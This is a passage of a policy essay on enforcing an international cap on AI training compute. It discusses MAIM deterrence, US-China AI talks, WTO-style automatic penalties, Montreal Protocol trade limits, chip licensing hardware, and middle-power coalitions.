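4. States would carry out the threat, and the other side would back down or at least respond in a limited way.

A state that noticed a dangerous project might first spy on it, then covertly sabotage it, for example by corrupting a training run, and then attack its power supply or data centre. Because each side expects the other to respond this way, neither makes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the situation between the great powers. To make it more stable, they propose that states discuss which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres away from cities, and perhaps accept inspections.

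MAIM requires less of governments than a treaty does. They don't have to trust each other or agree about loss of control, since each only has to fear the other's success. But MAIM is designed to stop a bid for superintelligence, not every training run above a fixed number of operations.

Critics have attacked nearly every premise of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for the research organisation RAND, object that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an obvious attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on an uncertain estimate of how close a rival is to AI dominance. This makes it look more like the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites than Cold War deterrence. A software breakthrough might also be invisible from outside, and a state that feared sabotage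 would have strong reasons to hide, disperse and protect its chips.

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) divides the argument into three conditions. China must expect an American ASI to disempower it, China must be willing to sabotage the project, and the United States must back down instead of escalating. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be only about a third. The third condition seems the least likely to hold, because a government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres might repair the damage, retaliate, or move the project under a mountain.

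In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI argues that the point at which AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly is a poor red line because it is vague, hard to see from outside and possibly too late. He would draw the line earlier, at something more observable. A compute cap could serve because a number is at least clear, although a government would still have to estimate from outside whether a rival had exceeded it.

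Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that large projects employ too many people and use too much hardware to stay secret from a determined intelligence service. They also argue that states can make red lines clearer by discussing them. Deterrence has often worked despite some ambiguity. They add that cyber sabotage is much less severe than a missile strike, so it need not start a war.

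The reply about visibility is fairly convincing for huge data centres and much less so for software. The reply about escalation is more troubling. Katzke and Futerman note that states are also more tempted to launch an attack that looks containable, and they cite a war game of an AI race in which countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Mild sabotage may therefore make the threat more believable and an attack more likely. Mild sabotage may also achieve less, since developers can restart a damaged run from a saved copy. MAIM perhaps best describes what could happen if an agreement failed, and that prospect gives both governments a reason to want one.

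### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments held their first AI dialogue as part of the September 2026 trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. At the Washington summit that followed, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

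In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with Chinese state television, wrote that the two sides should use the next round of talks to define a serious risk, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and settle what happens if one of them fails to report. That last item is the closest thing to enforcement on the agenda. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their own companies to report incidents.

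The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Bessent added that this had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

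Trump's statements are hard to reconcile. At the summit he called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed "anything to control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day he said the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU reports that he gave no details. Xi has spent much of the year promoting open-source AI and wider access for developing countries. Neither leader's remarks included a limit on training.

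United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round would be on 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced any results by early December, though Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

An incident channel could still help a future cap, because a government that detected a suspicious training run could ask about it before deciding whether to retaliate. But such channels tend to fail when relations are worst. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and contacts remained limited after the two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

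### Would each government restrain its own developers?

Reciprocity assumes that each country acts as a single player, but a company or a local official could break the cap against the government's wishes. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and colleagues, would assign this problem to national regulators with some independence from politics. China's political system has no real place for such a body, because the Communist Party appoints the officials and can overrule them.

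Communist Party control can make enforcement in China very fast. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. But the same officials could not act against a project that the leadership wanted. Local governments can also undermine enforcement. After Beijing launched an air-pollution plan in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors. A province that hosted a prized AI laboratory might protect it in similar ways.

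However, a Chinese regulator's independence from the party may matter less than it seems. China's civilian nuclear regulators also answer to the party, yet they are widely considered competent, and the IAEA inspects some of the plants. A treaty could similarly require expert regulators and access for outside inspectors instead of political neutrality. That would help enforce the cap against a disobedient company or province, but if China's leadership decided to cheat, other countries would have to depend on intelligence and whistleblowers.

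Chinese officials have just as much reason to doubt the United States. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which in 1999 rejected the ban on all nuclear tests that President Clinton had signed. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but the next one can drop it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal. American regulators have also become less independent, because Trump dismissed members of several independent agencies in 2025. The United States has courts, a free press and an opposition that might expose a secret project, but they can't make a president stay in a treaty.

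NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office. If Beijing expected his successor to abandon a cap, it would have good reason to spend those years building chip factories and training engineers. American officials who noticed might conclude that China was planning to leave first.

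## Which treaty designs depend less on shared interests?

A cap is fragile if it depends on two particular leaders staying in office. Drafters cannot make governments agree about ASI, but they can decide what happens when governments disagree. They can also change the consequences of staying outside the treaty and the burden of helping to enforce it.

### Penalties that apply unless everyone objects

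Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required a consensus that included the loser. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed this rule, so its members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. If the loser does not change its policy within a reasonable time, the winner can ask to raise tariffs against it. Arbitrators match the amount to the harm, and the members approve the request unless all of them object. The snapback that Britain, France and Germany triggered against Iran had a similar default (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2026).

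This reverse consensus matters most when members are lukewarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of a council's five members independently has a 60% chance of supporting a penalty. The penalty would pass 8% of the time under ordinary consensus and 99% of the time under reverse consensus, where only unanimous opposition can block it.

In a compute treaty, reverse consensus would stop a great power from protecting an ally by withholding its vote. It might also help a government that wanted to discipline an ally but avoid a quarrel, since it could truthfully say that the treaty left it no choice. MIRI's proposed emergency cuts to the cap work a little like reverse consensus, because they take effect before the council votes.

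But governments still have to carry out the penalty. The WTO can only authorize the winner of a dispute to retaliate, and a small country may find that authorization useless. In 2000 arbitrators allowed Ecuador to retaliate against the EU by up to $201.6 million a year over bananas. In 2007 they allowed Antigua and Barbuda to suspend $21 million a year of American intellectual-property rights over online gambling. Neither country retaliated. A compute treaty would have to oblige every member to withhold chips from a violator, instead of leaving that to the accuser.

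Reverse consensus also lets a malicious accuser abuse the process, since its vote alone is enough to let a penalty proceed. If each of the five members had an independent 10% chance of wanting to punish an innocent state, at least one would want to 41% of the time. At the WTO, independent panels and judges review a complaint before any penalty. A compute treaty could require a finding by inspectors first, preferably of something they can count, such as chips outside a registered site.

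Members could no longer block rulings, but any one of them could still block the appointment of judges to the WTO's Appellate Body, because appointments required ordinary consensus. The United States, which accused the judges of exceeding their powers, blocked a reappointment in 2016 and every appointment from 2017. In December 2019 the body fell below the three judges it needed to hear a case. A ruling under appeal has no effect, so a losing country could now block a ruling by appealing it to a body that could not hear cases, as Indonesia did in 2022 after losing a case about nickel. The EU, China and others created a substitute appeals process in 2020, without the United States.

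A government could do the same to a compute inspectorate. The MIRI draft's technical body, for example, depends on the United States and China for its head and its budget. Drafters could also make appointments and funding automatic, by keeping officials in office until members agree on successors and renewing last year's budget by default. A great power could still refuse to pay or ignore a finding, but it would have to do so openly, which is harder to defend than leaving a post vacant.

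### Trade limits on outsiders

Automatic penalties bind only a treaty's parties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-parties. Its parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties a year after the treaty took effect, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to them. A non-party could avoid these limits by showing that it complied with the protocol's rules, a provision that might suit Taiwan under a compute cap.

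The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-parties made joining self-enforcing. Each country would otherwise have done best by letting others give up ozone-depleting chemicals. Under the limits, a country outside the treaty lost trade with every party, so it lost more as membership grew. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so the first to join did not risk ending up in a small club. The threat of lost trade was credible because enforcing the limits served the parties' own interests, by keeping production from moving to non-parties. Every UN member state has since joined.

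A simplified version of the argument shows where it might fail. Suppose a country has M potential trading partners of equal size, and n of them have joined the treaty. Joining costs the country c, losing trade with one partner costs it s, and members do not trade with outsiders. Joining pays when

s × n > c + s × (M − n)

or equivalently when n > (M + c/s) / 2. With 100 partners, a c of 30 and an s of 1, the country should join once more than 65 others have. If c is above 100, it should stay out even if everyone else joins.

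For the United States, which led the effort to protect the ozone layer, the cost of acting was unusually low relative to the benefit. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls on ozone-depleting chemicals would bring the country about 65 times as much benefit as cost, even if no other country acted. A government that expects ASI to make it dominant, by contrast, could value its AI programme above all the trade it would lose by staying out of a cap. Trade limits therefore remove much of the commercial reason to stay out, but they do little to deter a government that hopes for military supremacy.

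Trade restrictions would probably work better on countries that want AI mainly for their economies. MIRI worries that companies in countries outside the treaty could undercut competitors that pay for monitoring, and that those competitors would lobby their governments not to join. A ban on importing AI services from outside the treaty would protect companies inside the coalition and give them a reason to defend it.

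But large outsiders can retaliate. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, China broadened its rare-earth controls in 2025 two weeks after the United States extended its own export controls to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Barrett's argument suggests that if the coalition is large when the rules take effect, few outsiders will be strong enough to retaliate, and the coalition may rarely have to carry out its threat. A coalition of that size, however, would probably have to include the United States or China, and preferably both.

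### Chips that several governments must approve

Some designs use chips whose permission to operate expires, which would stop a forbidden training run without a vote or an embargo. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design with thousands of small security circuits on each chip, each controlling something the chip needs. Each circuit has an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuit causes errors until it receives a new licence with a valid digital signature. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Under a gentler scheme, a chip whose licence has expired slows to 1% of its normal performance.

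A related design would seal the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, and adjusting a number within an agreed range a smaller majority. Licences could be delivered by any channel, so a military data centre would not need an internet connection.

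Choosing who holds the signing keys is as political as choosing who sits on a council. If the United States and China both had to sign every renewal, neither could train above the cap alone, but either could shut down the other's AI industry by refusing to sign. If any 11 of 20 governments could renew a licence, no single government would have that power, but the United States and China would each have to worry about how the other's allies would use their keys.

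Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare two kinds of agreement. In one, the chips only report what they have done, and governments punish violations by other means. In the other, the chips enforce rules that no government can change alone. To leave the second kind of agreement, a state would have to manufacture new chips without the controls, which would give others time to react.

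The second kind can also fail much worse. If one government secretly found a way to unlock its chips, everyone else's would stay locked, and that government could refuse to sign the update that fixed the flaw. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on reporting to be more stable in most circumstances, because a government that catches another cheating can abandon its own restrictions at once. They make an exception for cases where a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which they think is implausible for now. But under a compute cap, abandoning the restrictions would mean a second dangerous training run, so being able to respond faster helps little.

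Rivals would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a checking processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A hidden back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. They also suggest closely examining a random 1 in 1,000 finished devices, which would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same arithmetic, the chance is about 10% for a batch of 100 and almost 100% for a batch of 10,000, so sampling would be best at catching the large-scale cheating that a big training run requires.

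Little of this existed in 2026. Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms and puts approval by several parties in the lowest category, as a speculative idea without a prototype. Nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what should happen if one government does not respond. Hardware off-switches still need research and development. The H100 already contains a secure identity and counters that record its operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and the chip's system for proving what software it has run did not yet work across several chips at once. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, metering would be widespread in 2032 at the earliest, some years after the Chinese government hopes to be making chips with its own EUV machines. The roughly 20 million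 frontier AI chips already in use would have no such controls.

Hardware controls could remove the need for governments to agree on a punishment after a violation. Governments would still disagree over who can switch off whose chips, and Ansari expects many states to reject any system that gives one authority that power. The obvious solution is to require several independent governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

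Putting data centres in third countries would need no new chips. The United States and China might each place their largest clusters in a neutral state, with guards from both sides, and the host could cut the power even if the owner objected. The IAEA's fuel reserve in Kazakhstan, which holds up to 90 tonnes of reactor fuel for countries that lose their usual supply, is a modest nuclear precedent. But a small host would be exposed to pressure from both superpowers, and each superpower would have to store its most valuable models abroad. Spreading the clusters among several hosts would make it harder to capture them all, though it would not help with chips that a government had secretly kept at home.

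### Paying the enforcers

A government might support every measure so far and still refuse to ruin one of its own companies to enforce the cap. The UN Charter lets a state that suffers from carrying out sanctions consult the Security Council, but it doesn't promise compensation. Twenty-one governments used this right during the embargo on Iraq. The Montreal Protocol's parties went further in 1990 and created a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs of compliance. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

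A similar fund could pay the Netherlands for ASML's lost sales or South Korea for unsold memory chips. The sums would be small for a large coalition. If members producing half of the world's GDP shared the $9 billion of ASML sales that the American MATCH Act would put at risk, each would pay less than 0.02% of its GDP. Under the earlier decision rule, the "worried" government fell 3 short of acting against its ally, so a payment worth slightly more than 3 would change its choice.

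The draft treaties mostly make general promises and give few formulas. Miotti's text commits states to work on measures for sharing the benefits of safe AI but leaves those measures to be decided later. MIRI suggests that the United States, China and other founding members pay for most of the monitoring at first, because the expense would be a greater burden on small economies. MIRI's proposal would also fund safer research jobs for former AI developers, making them more expensive for a non-party to hire.

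Compensation deals with unequal costs, but it does not persuade a government that thinks ASI is harmless, or one that would rather see a rival punished than an ally. Governments that once left enforcement to others could also leave them to pay into the fund. Some states might exaggerate their losses, or start an AI project to be paid to stop it. Fixed payments for actions that others can check, such as a cancelled shipment, would reduce haggling. Members could also pay in advance, so that enforcers would not have to rely on a later parliament to approve the money.

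A state within reach of a violator's missiles may care more about protection than money. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory and received security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. An enforcing state would reasonably want a firmer commitment, such as an alliance with foreign troops stationed on its soil, but few governments will promise that over a dispute about AI compute. Protection against economic retaliation is easier to arrange. Since the end of 2023, an EU law has allowed the bloc to respond with tariffs and other restrictions when a foreign government uses trade to coerce a member.

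### A coalition without the superpowers

Alex Amadori and colleagues have designed an agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Members would accept the same kind of verification as in the MIRI draft and press all other countries to accept it too.

The pressure would rise in steps, each tied to a red line for AI research that members had agreed in advance:

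1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them.
2. As outsiders pursue more dangerous research, members tighten the export controls and add targeted sanctions.
3. Members impose broad embargoes and finally cut off all economic ties.
4. In extreme cases, members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right of self-defence.

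All members would take each step together, so that outsiders could not easily single one out for retaliation. Amadori and colleagues hope that a growing coalition could eventually change the superpowers' choice. If one superpower joined, the other would face economic isolation.

The entry threshold would be hard to reach without India. On 2024 figures, the EU and India together would just meet both conditions. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce about 30% of the world's GDP but have only about 9% of its people. Without India, they would need several more large countries to join, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. A coalition of the minimum size would also be far too small for trade alone to make joining worthwhile in the simple model above, so its first members would have to want the cap for its own sake.

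This design does not need a superpower to lead it, but superpowers can still resist it. One critic points out that Washington could press the members one at a time, offering each a good reason to leave early. Recent experience supports the criticism. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on semiconductors, critical minerals and other supplies, has 24 signatories, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. They include Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in June 2026 despite France's initial opposition. Brookings thinks middle powers that have not built their own framework still follow Washington by default.

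Amadori and colleagues concede that the first version of their proposal did not deal with this. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, but rely more on members' convictions about ASI. They think a government would be difficult to tempt away if it expected even a successful American ASI to end its independence. That may be true, but the coalition then depends on its members sharing that strong belief. They also accept that if the superpowers thought ASI was close, even total economic isolation might not stop them.

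Forethought, a research group, gives middle powers the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and recommends that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea use their leverage to help the United States beat China. Chatham House warns that junior partners have little room for manoeuvre if a superpower's priorities change. A government that followed Forethought's advice would be in a poor position to enforce a cap on the United States, though it might be more likely to keep its supply of chips.

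A proposal for multi-sovereign AI deterrence, which builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would give more states the power to intervene. An international organisation would concentrate most advanced chips in a few closely monitored sites away from cities and supervise frontier development there. A vote by perhaps 30% of member states could switch off a dangerous project. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack the site. A great power could not protect its ally simply by refusing to vote.

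Suppose a treaty has ten members, each with an independent 30% chance of being willing to stop a particular violator. At least three would be willing 62% of the time, but at least six, a majority, would be willing only 5% of the time. If each had a 5% chance of wanting to stop a harmless project, at least three would want to only about 1% of the time. In practice, members of the same bloc would vote together, so the risk of abuse would be higher.

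Both proposals would have middle powers pressure the superpowers. Amadori and colleagues start with trade, while the multi-sovereign plan gives a larger role to European nuclear powers. Under that plan, France and Britain would strengthen their deterrents and announce in advance which kinds of AI development might make them intervene. An attack on an American data centre could start a nuclear war. In response to this risk, the plan reserves strikes for cases where milder steps have failed, and it cites Ukrainian strikes inside Russia, which have not led to nuclear retaliation. But Ukraine was already fighting off an invasion, so its experience is weak evidence of how Washington would react to a preventive strike by an ally. The plan itself leaves open whether this coercive approach would do more good than harm.

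### An ally's undeclared cluster

Suppose that the United States and China have both joined a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. China then discovers 20,000 H100s in an unregistered building in a country allied with the United States, and nobody outside the building knows what the chips are being used for. At the 40% utilization used earlier, they could pass the cap in about 35 hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days.

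The middle column below follows the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues but adds an invented six-week delay. The next column describes a hypothetical treaty with automatic penalties, inspections that go ahead unless three-quarters of the council objects, and seven-day licences on newer chips.

| Time since China's complaint | Consensus council | Automatic penalties | Operations possible by then |
|---|---|---|---|
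| 1 day | The ally has not yet had to reply | Inspectors enter the building | 7 × 10²³ |
| 2 days | The ally has acknowledged the complaint | Inspectors report the chips, and members must stop supplying the ally | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 9 days | The ally has given its explanation, and the council is discussing it | The last licences expire | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 weeks | The United States agrees to an inspection | Any older chips can still run | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |

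Under the consensus council, the United States can protect its ally without defending it openly. It can ask for more of China's intelligence, object to the wording of the inspectors' instructions, and suggest that the ally forgot to register a commercial site. After six weeks, the chips could have done more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Even if the inspectors then found a forbidden training run, the United States could veto a ruling.

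China could act alone, but Article XII of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would normally require it to try milder steps first, including an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States also has a veto. If those steps failed, China would have to choose between accepting the cluster and attacking an American ally.

Automatic penalties would spare the American government a vote against its ally, but it would still have to stop Nvidia from shipping chips to that ally. If it refused, it would be breaking the treaty, and the other members would have to decide whether to apply the same penalties to the United States. Many would probably hesitate. South Korea could still withhold memory, and the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, though neither step would affect chips the ally already had. A compensation fund might persuade the two countries to act anyway.

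The ally might have an innocent explanation. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university could exceed the limit for unregistered chips by mistake. Penalties should therefore be much milder for a small cluster than for 20,000 chips, and should end automatically once the owner registers the chips and admits monitors. The ally might also claim that the chips were lost or stolen. Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing to renew the licences of missing chips, which would not hurt an honest government because it would no longer have the chips.

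Licences would limit the damage from chips that had them, but a seven-day licence would be too long to prevent a breach, because 20,000 H100s could perform almost five times the permitted number of operations in that time. The licence would have to last less than 35 hours to keep them under the cap. If the building held older chips without licences, neither treaty would stop them. The United States would have to persuade its ally to switch them off, or another state would have to cut the power by force.
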